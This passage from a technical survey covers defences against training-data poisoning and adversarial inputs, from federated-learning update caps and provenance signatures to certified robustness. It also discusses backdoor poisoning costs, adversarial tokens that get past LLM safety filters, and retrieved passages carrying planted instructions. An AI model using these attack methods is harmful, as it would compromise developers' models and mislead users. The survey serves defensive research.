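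Charging for accounts limits k to the attacker's money divided by the price. Suppose each account costs $5 and may contribute ten documents. An attacker would need 100,000 accounts, or $500,000, to supply 1 per cent of a collection of 100 million documents. But supplying 250 documents, roughly what the pretraining backdoors described earlier needed, would take only 25 accounts, or $125. Raising the cost of this smaller attack to $1 million would mean charging $40,000 per account, and hardly any honest person would join at that price. A price can therefore stop an attack that needs a fixed fraction of a large dataset, but not one that needs a small fixed number of examples.

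A quota per domain has the same weakness. The cheap attack on LAION-400M buys the domains with the most images per dollar. If the dataset took at most ten images from any domain, and each domain cost $10 a year, controlling 40,000 images would cost $40,000 instead of $60, but controlling 250 would still cost only $250. The quota would also discard most of the honest data, because LAION-400M draws on about 5.6 million domains and could therefore keep at most 56 million of its 408 million images. The publisher could exempt large sites that it trusts, but many of those let anyone post.

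For general web crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This forces the attacker to buy more domains, but an attacker that owns 20 can put every poisoned pair on all of them. Adding a quota makes the rule more effective. If each pair must appear on r sites and each site may support at most q pairs, an attacker with k sites can plant at most kq/r pairs. However, the rule would exclude the many legitimate images that appear on only one site.

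### Building the limit into federated learning

In *federated learning*, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to a group of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and repeats the process. Each update reaches the server as a list of numbers, so the server can restrict it directly.

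Without a restriction, one client can take over the model by sending whatever numbers it likes. It doesn't have to train on any data. Suppose 30 clients take part in a round and the attacker wants to move a parameter by 0.5. It sends 15, which the averaging divides by 30 to get 0.5. The mean doesn't limit the effect of such a value, as in the earlier example with 101 numbers.

#### Tolerating a few dishonest clients

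A *Byzantine* participant is one that may do anything, and computer scientists have designed many averaging rules that tolerate a limited number of them. One simple rule, the trimmed mean, assumes that at most k clients are dishonest. For each parameter, the server discards the k highest and k lowest values and averages the rest. A dishonest value can enter the average only if it lies within the range of the honest ones, because any value outside that range would be among the k highest or k lowest.

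For example, eight honest clients send values between 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send 50. The ordinary mean is about 10. After the server drops the two highest and two lowest values, the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The attackers do better to send 0.3, which the server can't distinguish from an honest value. This still gives them some influence, which grows when honest clients have very different data. The rule may also discard values from honest clients whose data are unusual.

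Many other rules are meant to identify and exclude suspicious updates. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can design updates that satisfy these rules, much as poisoned examples can pass a filter.

The server also has to choose k with some margin. If 5 per cent of a large pool of clients are dishonest, a random group of 30 contains 1.5 of them on average. But about 1.6 per cent of groups contain five or more, so the server should expect around 16 such groups in 1,000 rounds.

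#### Limiting the size of an update

The server can instead cap the Euclidean length of each update and shrink or reject anything longer. If 30 clients take part and the cap is 4, one client can contribute at most 4/30, or about 0.13, to the average, whatever update it sends.

In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested how well this protects against attackers who know the cap. In one experiment, 3,383 clients, 30 per round, trained a model to read handwritten digits, and the attacker wanted it to read 7s as 1s. Without a cap, a single client could cause this in one round by multiplying its update by 30. A cap of 4 prevented it, even when the attacker used three methods designed to work within the cap.

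An attacker that takes part in every round can build up influence gradually. Without a cap, one such client made the model misread more than 95 per cent of the targeted 7s. Tightening the cap to 1 prevented this with hardly any loss of accuracy, because honest clients also had many 7s and their updates outweighed the attacker's.

The cap worked less well when the attacker targeted rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style. Few honest clients have examples of these, so their updates do little to correct the attacker's changes. A smaller cap slows the attacker but also makes it harder for the model to learn from honest clients with rare data.

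#### Checking an update that the server can't see

An update can reveal a lot about a client's private data, so many systems hide individual updates from the server. In *secure aggregation*, the server can compute only their sum. In one method, pairs of clients agree on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. If Anna's value is 3, Ben's is 5 and their random number is 17, Anna sends 20 and Ben sends −12. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct sum, without either value being revealed. But the server can't check whether Anna's value was 3 or a million, so it can't cap each client's value.

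Cryptographers solve this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the server that a hidden value satisfies a condition without revealing anything else about it. The client first sends a commitment, which hides the value but prevents the client from changing it later. As *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) explains, RoFL builds on commitments of the form

C = g^w × h^r

where w is the hidden value, r is a random number that conceals it, and g and h are public. Multiplying two clients' commitments gives g^(w₁+w₂) × h^(r₁+r₂), which is a commitment to the sum of their values. The server can therefore check the commitments against the total it receives. Each client also proves that its committed values respect the cap, and the server rejects any proof that fails.

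These checks can require a lot of extra communication. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) compares how much data each client must send under several systems when up to 5 per cent of clients are dishonest. The figures are for proving a limit on each entry of the update, and two of them, one for RoFL and one for EIFFeL, are extrapolations.

| System | 100 clients, 10,000 parameters | 1,000 clients, 262,144 parameters | What happens to an invalid update |
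|---|---|---|---|
| Updates visible to the server | 31 KB | 705 KB | The server can remove it |
| RoFL | Over 2 MB | Over 51 MB | The server detects it but can't complete the sum without it |
| EIFFeL | 94 MB | 240 GB | The system removes it |
| ACORN-detect | 47 KB | 1.03 MB | The server detects it but can't complete the sum without it |
| ACORN-robust | 365 KB | 1.35 MB | The system removes it |

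RoFL needs so much communication because each client sends a separate commitment for every parameter. In EIFFeL, the clients share the work of checking one another, and the amount each client sends grows with the square of the number of clients, which is manageable for small groups. *EIFFeL* (2021) reports that with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a digit classifier reached the same accuracy as an unpoisoned one, and each training round took 2.4 seconds. ACORN reduces communication by having each client commit to its entire update with a single 256-bit string.

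ACORN-detect has low overhead, but one dishonest client can stop a round by sending an invalid update. ACORN-robust finds and removes such clients. Its communication rises to 14 MB per client if a third of the clients may be dishonest, and its proof of privacy assumes that the server follows the protocol.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for large models. A client running ACORN-detect on a laptop needs up to 80 seconds to produce a proof covering 250,000 parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for a billion would take almost four days per round.

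A valid proof shows only that an update is small enough, so a malicious update can still pass. The limit also applies to each client separately, so an attacker who can register thousands of clients can still take over the model. Cryptography doesn't control who joins, so the operator has to.

### Signatures and trusted samples

Outside federated learning, a defender can record who supplied each piece of data. One tool for this is a *digital signature*, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file but anyone can check. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends that organisations sign their original data, have each person sign any changes they make, and keep the record in a ledger that people can add to but not alter. It also recommends checking the database's signed credentials before each training run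 and stopping if the check fails.

A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether its contents are accurate. Signatures help enforce a budget by identifying parties whose contributions the defender can count. In the company with 200 labellers, signatures would stop one labeller from submitting work under another's name. With partition-and-vote, the company could also give each labeller a separate partition, so that two dishonest labellers would control at most two of the 200 votes.

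Signatures also help after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe *poison forensics*, which traces a detected attack on a deployed model back to the training examples that caused it. If those examples are signed, the defender can remove everything else from the same signer. But someone who steals a key can sign poisoned data until the owner replaces the key.

Most web pages carry no such signatures, and a developer who accepted only signed pages would have little to train on. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that methods of tracing content's origin depend on coordination that doesn't yet exist between institutions.

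#### What a small trusted dataset can do

Even without signatures, a defender can check some of the data by hand. The checked examples can supply the averages for a filter, so that poisoned data can't distort them. A random check can also estimate how much of the dataset is poisoned. If a fraction η is poisoned and inspectors recognise poison when they see it, the chance that they find none in s randomly chosen examples is

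(1 − η)^s

For η = 1 per cent, checking 300 examples brings the chance of missing every tampered one below 5 per cent. But if an attacker has planted 250 documents among 10 million, inspectors would have to read about 120,000 to be equally sure of finding one. Checking by hand can therefore enforce a limit of 1 per cent with little effort, but not a limit of a few hundred documents in a large collection. Clean-label poisoning is even harder to catch, since inspectors may see nothing wrong with it.

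#### Proving which data a model learned from

A company that buys a trained model may be able to inspect the dataset without knowing whether the developer used it. A *proof of training data* would show that the model came from that dataset and nothing else. In one approach, the developer publishes hashes of the data in the order it was used, together with the random seeds, and saves the model's parameters at regular intervals. A checker then repeats some stretches of training and compares the results with the saved parameters.

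Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run. If the developer slipped extra data into two of 1,000 stretches of training and the checker repeats 50 at random, the chance of catching it is about 10 per cent. Different computer chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to allow small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer might hide changes within them. A successful proof would show that the model was trained on the declared data, but not that those data were clean.

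### The 2025 guidance on data security

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced guidance on securing AI data to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). CISA wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

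The agencies adopt most of Carlini and colleagues' proposals, including hashes for listed files and delayed or randomly ordered snapshots. They also want curators to periodically re-download the data they list and investigate any changes. They admit that web crawls have no trusted original to compare against. They advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use such data until better infrastructure exists.

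Many organisations build on another company's model instead of collecting web data themselves. The agencies recommend that they ask the developer for a formal assurance that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This assurance is weak because a developer that never looked for poisoned data could truthfully give it. The agencies describe filtering at this scale as a best-effort task and say that prescribing exact methods is currently impractical.

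The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are only a few, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this does little against backdoors. The guidance sets no corruption budget, so an organisation that follows it still has to work out how many examples an attacker could alter.

### Who has to be trusted

Each mechanism replaces a general worry about the data with trust in particular people or organisations.

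| Mechanism | Limit it enforces | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Nobody can replace a file after the curator hashes it, though a site's owner can still remove it | The curator, and whoever runs the download software |
| Delayed or randomly ordered snapshots | A harmful edit must survive longer to enter the dataset | The site's operator and its moderators |
| Identity checks | Number of accounts per person | Whoever checks identities |
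| Price per account | Number of accounts for a given sum of money | Whoever issues the accounts |
| Quota per domain | Number of examples from each domain | The data collector |
| Byzantine-tolerant averaging | Influence of up to k dishonest clients in each round | The server, and whoever admits clients |
| Cap on visible updates | Influence of each client in each round | The server, and whoever admits clients |
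| Proofs about hidden updates | The same, without showing updates to the server | Whoever admits clients, and the server to enforce the check |
| Signed provenance | No contribution or change without a known signer | The signers, and whoever issues their keys |
| Random checks by hand | Fraction of the data that contains recognisable poison | The inspectors |
| Proof of training data | Little or no training on undeclared data, depending on how much the checker repeats | The checker, and the curator of the declared data |

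## What can be certified when changes to test inputs are limited?

Controls on training data do nothing about an attacker who waits until the model is finished and then alters an input. To withstand this, the model has to be right on every input in the perturbation set B(x), not only on x itself. Theorists measure how well it does with the *worst-case loss*:

worst-case loss at x = the largest loss of f on any x′ in B(x)

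If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss at x is 1 whenever the model gets any input in B(x) wrong. The average worst-case loss over all test inputs is the model's error rate against the best possible attacker.

B(x) usually has too many elements to check, so researchers bound this error rate from above and below. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 ordinary images, an attack finds changes that cause errors on 200 of those 900, and certificates prove that no allowed change can cause an error on 600. The model's accuracy against the best possible attacker is then between 60 and 70 per cent. This range could narrow if a better attack lowered the upper bound or a better proof raised the lower one.

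### Four ways to limit a change

| Limit | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| Change to every pixel | Move each colour value by at most ε |
| Total change | Make any change whose Euclidean length is at most ε |
| A few features | Set up to k features to anything |
| Patch | Replace everything inside one square of limited size, anywhere in the image |

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255. A per-pixel limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to eight steps. A change of Euclidean length 1 could move one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

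A certificate for one of these limits may be of little use for another. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values, and a change of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over them moves each by less than one of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. But turning a black square of 5 by 5 pixels white is a change of length 8.7, far more than any Euclidean certificate discussed below covers.

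### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* is the most widely used way to certify large image classifiers. It turns any classifier f into a new one that works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each noisy copy with f.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner stays the same after any change to the image shorter than

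R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the cloud moves with the image when the attacker moves it. The defender knows that f gives the wrong answer on 10 per cent of the cloud, but not where those copies lie. In the worst case, they all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction the attacker is moving. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64, because 10 per cent of the cloud lies beyond it. An attacker who moves the image that far puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, so the vote is tied.

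A flat boundary is the worst case for the defender, so the guarantee holds for every classifier f. No better guarantee is possible from pA and pB alone, because f might have such a boundary. Lecuyer and colleagues' earlier version, derived from differential privacy, gave smaller radii for the same votes. Rose and Oprea's certificates for noisy training samples, described earlier, extend the same idea to poisoning.

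#### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. They set pB to 1 − pA, its largest possible value. Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

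The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the defender can't rule out that about 7 in 100,000 would get a different one, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. A thousand times as many copies would raise this only to about 5.3σ.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Answering without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. To keep wrong answers rare, the system abstains when the vote is close. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the winning class gets barely half the votes. The certificate guarantees that no other class wins there, but the system may often abstain.

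As with other randomised defences, the attacker may know f, σ and the whole procedure but must not be able to predict the noise, so the defender has to draw fresh noise for every image.

#### Choosing the noise

More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for one classifier at several noise levels on CIFAR-10. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and certified 57.0 per cent at a radius of 0.5, but none at a radius of 1. At σ = 1, it certified 19.3 per cent at a radius of 1, but only 32.2 per cent at 0.5, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 48.0 per cent.

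Sun's group therefore lets the noise level depend on the image. An attacker might then alter the image so that the system picks a different noise level. To prevent this, a second smoothed classifier picks the level, and the defender certifies that choice as well. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The method takes about 60 per cent more computing time than ordinary smoothing.

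The adaptive system's gain depends on the radius. On ImageNet, a fixed noise level of 0.5 certified more images than the adaptive system at every tested radius up to 1.5. At a radius of 2, the fixed level certified none, while the adaptive system certified 17 per cent.

Smoothing works only if f can classify noisy images correctly. A defender can train f on them, or put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Recent systems use a diffusion model as the denoiser, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Its estimate of the noise is sometimes wrong, which makes the denoised picture slightly wrong too. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes the denoised picture especially hard to classify, and train the classifier on those pictures. On ImageNet, this gave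 a certified accuracy of 64 per cent at a radius of 1, compared with 59 per cent when the classifier was trained on pictures denoised from ordinary random noise.

### Certificates without sampling

A defender can avoid sampling by calculating how far a change to the input could move the model's output. *Interval bound propagation* does this by passing a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. Most layers add up their inputs with fixed weights. If each input lies within r of its central value, the weighted sum differs from its own central value by at most r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, often comes next, and the defender applies it to both ends of the range.

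At the last layer, the defender needs the score of the correct class to stay above every other score. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the goal as a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each other score. If all the lower bounds are positive, the answer is certified.

These ranges can be much too wide, like those that a defender can track through a training run, because the calculation treats related values as if they were independent. The method may then fail to certify an answer that is safe.

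Defenders deal with this by training the network so that its own interval bounds stay narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training rely on interval bounds. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) gives results for CIFAR-10. A network trained on interval bounds for changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel had a certified accuracy of 35.3 per cent, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 35.4 per cent. The bounds were therefore nearly exact, but the network classified only 48.9 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For the smaller limit of 2/255, a related method called STAPS certified 62.7 per cent and classified 79.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

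#### Networks with limited sensitivity

When changes are limited in Euclidean length, a defender can build a network whose output changes by at most K times the length of the change to its input, where K is a *Lipschitz constant*. Suppose a two-class model answers "yes" when its score is positive, and the score is 0.6. If K is 1, no change shorter than 0.6 can bring the score to zero. In general, the certified radius, the length below which no change can alter the answer, is the size of the score divided by K.

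A simple bound on K is the product of the bounds for each layer. If each of 30 layers could stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 190,000, and the certified radius would be tiny. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this with operations that never stretch distances, such as rotating the features or shifting part of the image sideways. They prove that a common image operation, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, preserves all distances only if all the weight is on one neighbour, which makes the operation a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. They trained such networks with up to two billion parameters.

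A LipNeXt model produces its answer and its certificate in a single run, and the certificate cannot fail because of an unlucky sample.

### The certified accuracy of recent models

The table gives some of the strongest results from 2025 and 2026 for changes of limited Euclidean length. All accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy and radius |
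|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, trained with extra generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 at 0.14; 68.6 at 0.28; 55.8 at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with a denoiser (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 75.2 | 69.6 at 0.25; 62.8 at 0.5; 46.6 at 1 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for small changes | 57.0 | 41.2 at 0.14 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for large changes | 41.0 | 22.4 at 1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing with a denoiser (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 79 | 74 at 0.5; 64 at 1; 56 at 1.5 |
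| ImageNet | Smoothing with a denoiser and fixed noise (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4 | 64.4 at 0.5; 52.4 at 1 |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is much more accurate on unaltered images and certifies about as many images at a radius of 0.28 as the smoothed classifier does at 0.25. On ImageNet, smoothing does far better, partly because it can use any large pretrained classifier. But Hedayatnia's group tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each of its ImageNet figures could be off by eight to ten percentage points.

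Certified accuracy on ImageNet has improved a lot since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 37 per cent at a radius of 1. Progress on CIFAR-10 has been less even. Hedayatnia and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones and found that a 2019 training method certified 63.4 per cent at 0.5, slightly more than their own.

The results in the table may not be the best published. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports better results on CIFAR-10 than the methods in an established benchmark. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best results on CIFAR-10 for changes of 8/255 to every pixel come from networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, not from interval training.

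*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 81.1 per cent at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but this needs caution. The method estimates the vote from a formula that approximates how the network responds to noise, instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies. The radius is valid only if the approximation is, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense. When the researchers counted real votes from a network trained without noise, as theirs was, they could certify only 0.8 per cent of images at this radius. This suggests that the formula doesn't match the real votes of such a network.

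### Changes to a few pixels or a patch

When an attacker can change only a few pixels but can set them to anything, voting works better than adding noise, for the same reason it does against poisoning. Levine and Feizi showed in 2020 how to certify image classifiers by basing each vote on only a small part of the image.

Suppose each vote is based on 45 randomly chosen pixels out of 784, and the attacker changes five. About 74 per cent of the votes use none of the changed pixels, so the attacker can influence at most 26 per cent. If the vote on the clean image is 80 to 20, the worst possible result is 54 to 46. As in bagging, the defender has to estimate the full vote from a sample.

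A patch is easier to handle because its pixels are next to each other. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and each vote is based on a vertical band four pixels wide. One band starts at each column, wrapping round the edge if needed. A patch five pixels wide overlaps only eight of the 32 bands, so it can't change the answer if the leading class is more than 16 votes ahead. This certificate involves no random sampling, but a model using only an eighth of the picture makes many mistakes.

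#### Covering the patch

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed a method called PatchCleanser that keeps most of the picture. The defender prepares a set of masks, blank squares large enough and close enough together that at least one of them completely hides any permitted patch. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough to hide a patch of 32 by 32 pixels wherever it is. The defender then proceeds as follows:

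1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the answer stays the same throughout, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch can make this procedure return a wrong answer. Some mask M hides the patch, whatever its content, leaving only clean pixels. The model's answer is therefore right under M, and stays right when the defender adds a second mask. If all 36 answers agree in the first step, they match the answer under M, so they are right. If the majority is wrong, the answer under M passes the second step. A wrong minority answer can't pass, because M is among the second masks and adding it restores the right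 answer.

To issue the certificate, the defender has to classify the image under all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs. The model also has to recognise the object with up to 16 per cent of the picture missing, which is difficult if the object is small. The guarantee covers only one patch of the expected size, and a larger patch could stick out from under every mask.

### Text added to a prompt

Counting also works for text. Developers often put a safety filter in front of a language model to catch harmful requests, and attackers get past such filters by adding apparently meaningless tokens. In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a defence called *erase-and-check*. If the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end of a prompt, the defender runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version with the last 1 to d tokens removed. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags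 any version.

If the attacker added at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags the original, the system rejects the attacked prompt, whatever tokens the attacker added. So if the filter catches 95 per cent of unaltered harmful requests, the system is certified to catch at least 95 per cent of the same requests after such an attack. The defender can prove this without studying the filter's inner workings.

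The cost depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. The table gives the number of checks for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| What the attacker may add | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens anywhere | 166,751 |

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless texts. If its errors on the shortened versions were independent, it would reject about 10 per cent of harmless prompts with 21 checks and nearly all of them with 1,811. In practice the versions resemble each other, so the errors tend to coincide, but the defender still has to measure how many harmless prompts are rejected.

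The limit applies only to added text. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request or finds one of the 5 per cent of requests the filter misses.

### Corrupted search results

Many language models look up documents before they answer, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. An attacker may be able to plant a false or manipulative page among the results. If the model reads all the passages together, one corrupted passage can contain an instruction to ignore the others, so limiting the number of corrupted passages doesn't by itself limit the damage.

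RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, isolates the retrieved passages so that the number of corrupted ones matters. The model answers the question once from each passage alone, and the system then combines the answers. A corrupted passage can completely control its own answer but can't affect the others.

For multiple-choice questions, the system can count votes. Free-text answers are harder to combine because two correct answers may use different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from them.

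Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the system retrieves ten passages and answers separately from each. Seven answers contain "1889", one contains "1887", and two contain no date. The system keeps keywords that occur at least three times. An attacker who replaces one passage can lower the count for "1889" only to six and raise the count for "1887" only to two, and any new keyword would occur only once, so the system still keeps "1889" and no other date. If the attacker can't move any other keyword across the threshold and the model writes its final answer deterministically, the attacker can't change that answer. If some keywords are close enough to the threshold to cross it, the defender has to check every set of keywords the attacker could cause the system to keep.

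With ten passages, the system must produce ten separate answers and then a final one. It also loses answers that require combining two passages, such as one that names a company's founder and another that gives the founder's birthplace. It can't certify a fact that only one passage contains, because a true fact with one source looks the same as a false one planted by the attacker.

The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of corrupted passages among the search results, not on the whole web. An attacker who plants ten well-optimised pages may take all ten places in the results. As with training data, the defender needs a rule that ties the number of corrupted passages to something scarce, such as allowing only one passage per website.

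### When robust learning is possible

A certificate covers the predictions of a trained model. Learning theory studies whether a learner, given enough clean examples, can find a model with low worst-case loss.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that if a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, a learner can get its worst-case error arbitrarily close to that of the best rule in the class, for any perturbation set the defender knows. Finite VC dimension is also the condition for ordinary learning to be possible, so allowing an attacker to alter test inputs doesn't make any learnable class unlearnable. But the number of examples in their bound can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will finish in a reasonable time.

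They also proved that the learner may have to use a rule from outside the class. For example, suppose an attacker can fool each of three rules in the class, but each on a different third of all inputs. Any one rule has a worst-case error of one third. But the attacker can fool only one of the three on any given input, so a majority vote, which may lie outside the class, is always right.

#### When the defender doesn't know the set

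The theorem requires the defender to know B(x), which can't be learned from ordinary training data. Suppose a classifier sees one number, genuine positives are all 60 or more, and genuine negatives are all 40 or less. If the attacker can lower positive inputs by up to 15, a safe cutoff has to lie between 40 and 45. If the attacker can instead raise negative inputs by up to 15, the cutoff has to lie between 55 and 60. The training data are the same in both cases, but no cutoff is safe in both.

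An actual attack, such as an altered positive input that scores 47, would settle the matter. In 2021, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro studied a learner that interacts with an attacker who tries to break its current model. Their bounds on how many successful attacks the learner has to see depend on the VC dimension and the *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. It is infinite even for cutoffs on a line, because the opponent can always pick another number between the known negatives and the known positives.

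### Arbitrary inputs and the option to abstain

In 2020, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser proved a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and replaces any number of test inputs with anything, but the guarantee allows the classifier to abstain.

Their algorithm starts with n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, some of which may come from the attacker. It first trains an ordinary rule h. Then it looks for another rule in the class that agrees with h on almost all the training examples but disagrees with it on a noticeable share of the test batch. If it finds one, the training data don't determine the answers to the test inputs where the two rules disagree, so the classifier abstains on those inputs. The algorithm repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

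The result guarantees that the classifier gives wrong answers on at most a small fraction ε of the test batch and abstains on at most a similar fraction of genuine inputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, ε is of order √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension. If v is 100 and n is a million, that is about 1 per cent.

Other assumptions take the place of the action limit:

- The training data are clean, and the genuine inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.
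- Some rule in the class gives the correct label to every input, including those the attacker invents.
- The defender can wait for a whole batch of test inputs before answering any of them.
- Abstaining on the attacker's inputs is acceptable.

The last assumption suits a spam filter that can send doubtful messages to a person. It is less suitable for a car that has to react to an altered stop sign, because the classifier may abstain on every sign the attacker has changed.

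Like the earlier bounds on average error, this guarantee doesn't protect any particular input. An error rate of 1 per cent allows 10,000 wrong answers in a batch of a million inputs, and the attacker may need only one.

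## Do limits on test inputs hold against real attackers?

Most certificates for test inputs assume that the attacker changed an original input by at most a stated amount. The server receives only the altered input, so it can't check this assumption. If it had the original, it could classify that instead.

Checking whether an input lies close to some possible original doesn't separate forged inputs from untouched ones, because every input is at distance zero from itself. Limits on training data are easier to check, since a company can at least count the labels each labeller submits.

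The server can only check properties of the input it holds:

| What a certificate assumes | What the server can check |
|---|---|
| The attacker moved each colour value by at most 8 steps | Each value lies between 0 and 255 |
| The attacker added at most 20 tokens to the prompt | The total length of the prompt |
| The attacker corrupted at most one of ten retrieved passages | The number of passages and the website each came from |

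These checks sometimes imply a limit on the attacker, but usually a much looser one. Rejecting prompts longer than 100 tokens guarantees that an attacker added no more than 100. But checking that colour values lie between 0 and 255 still allows every possible picture.

### Certificates for inputs that are already altered

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "stop sign" and certifies that label within a radius of 0.64. An attacker ignores the assumed limit and changes the photograph by a distance of 5, and the classifier now labels it "speed limit". The server calculates a certificate for the altered photograph and again gets a radius of 0.64. This certificate is valid even though the label is wrong, because it guarantees only that no change smaller than 0.64 to the altered photograph would change the label.

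Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Researchers can treat a certificate as protection from attack because they know the right answers for their test images, but a deployed system doesn't have those answers. Attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, because they often lie just past the point where the answer changes, but no theory supports relying on this.

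The certificate is still useful if there is some other reason to believe the attacker stayed within the limit. If the attacker moved the image by less than the certified radius, the model would have given the original image the same answer, so the attack failed.

The limit also has to use the right measure of distance. For an input with d features, a certificate that covers changes of Euclidean length up to r guarantees protection when every feature changes at once only if each changes by at most r/√d, which is tiny for photographs like those discussed earlier. Slightly rotating a picture can easily exceed either limit.

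Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, because the certified radius shows where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted people. Seeing the radius doesn't help an attacker who can't exceed it, but one who can may find an attack sooner.

They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. This fear is a prediction about how people will use certificates rather than evidence of a flaw in the proofs.

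### Five kinds of freedom

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, sorts attackers by what they may submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes nobody could notice | No convincing example found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
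| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | An advertisement that secretly gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

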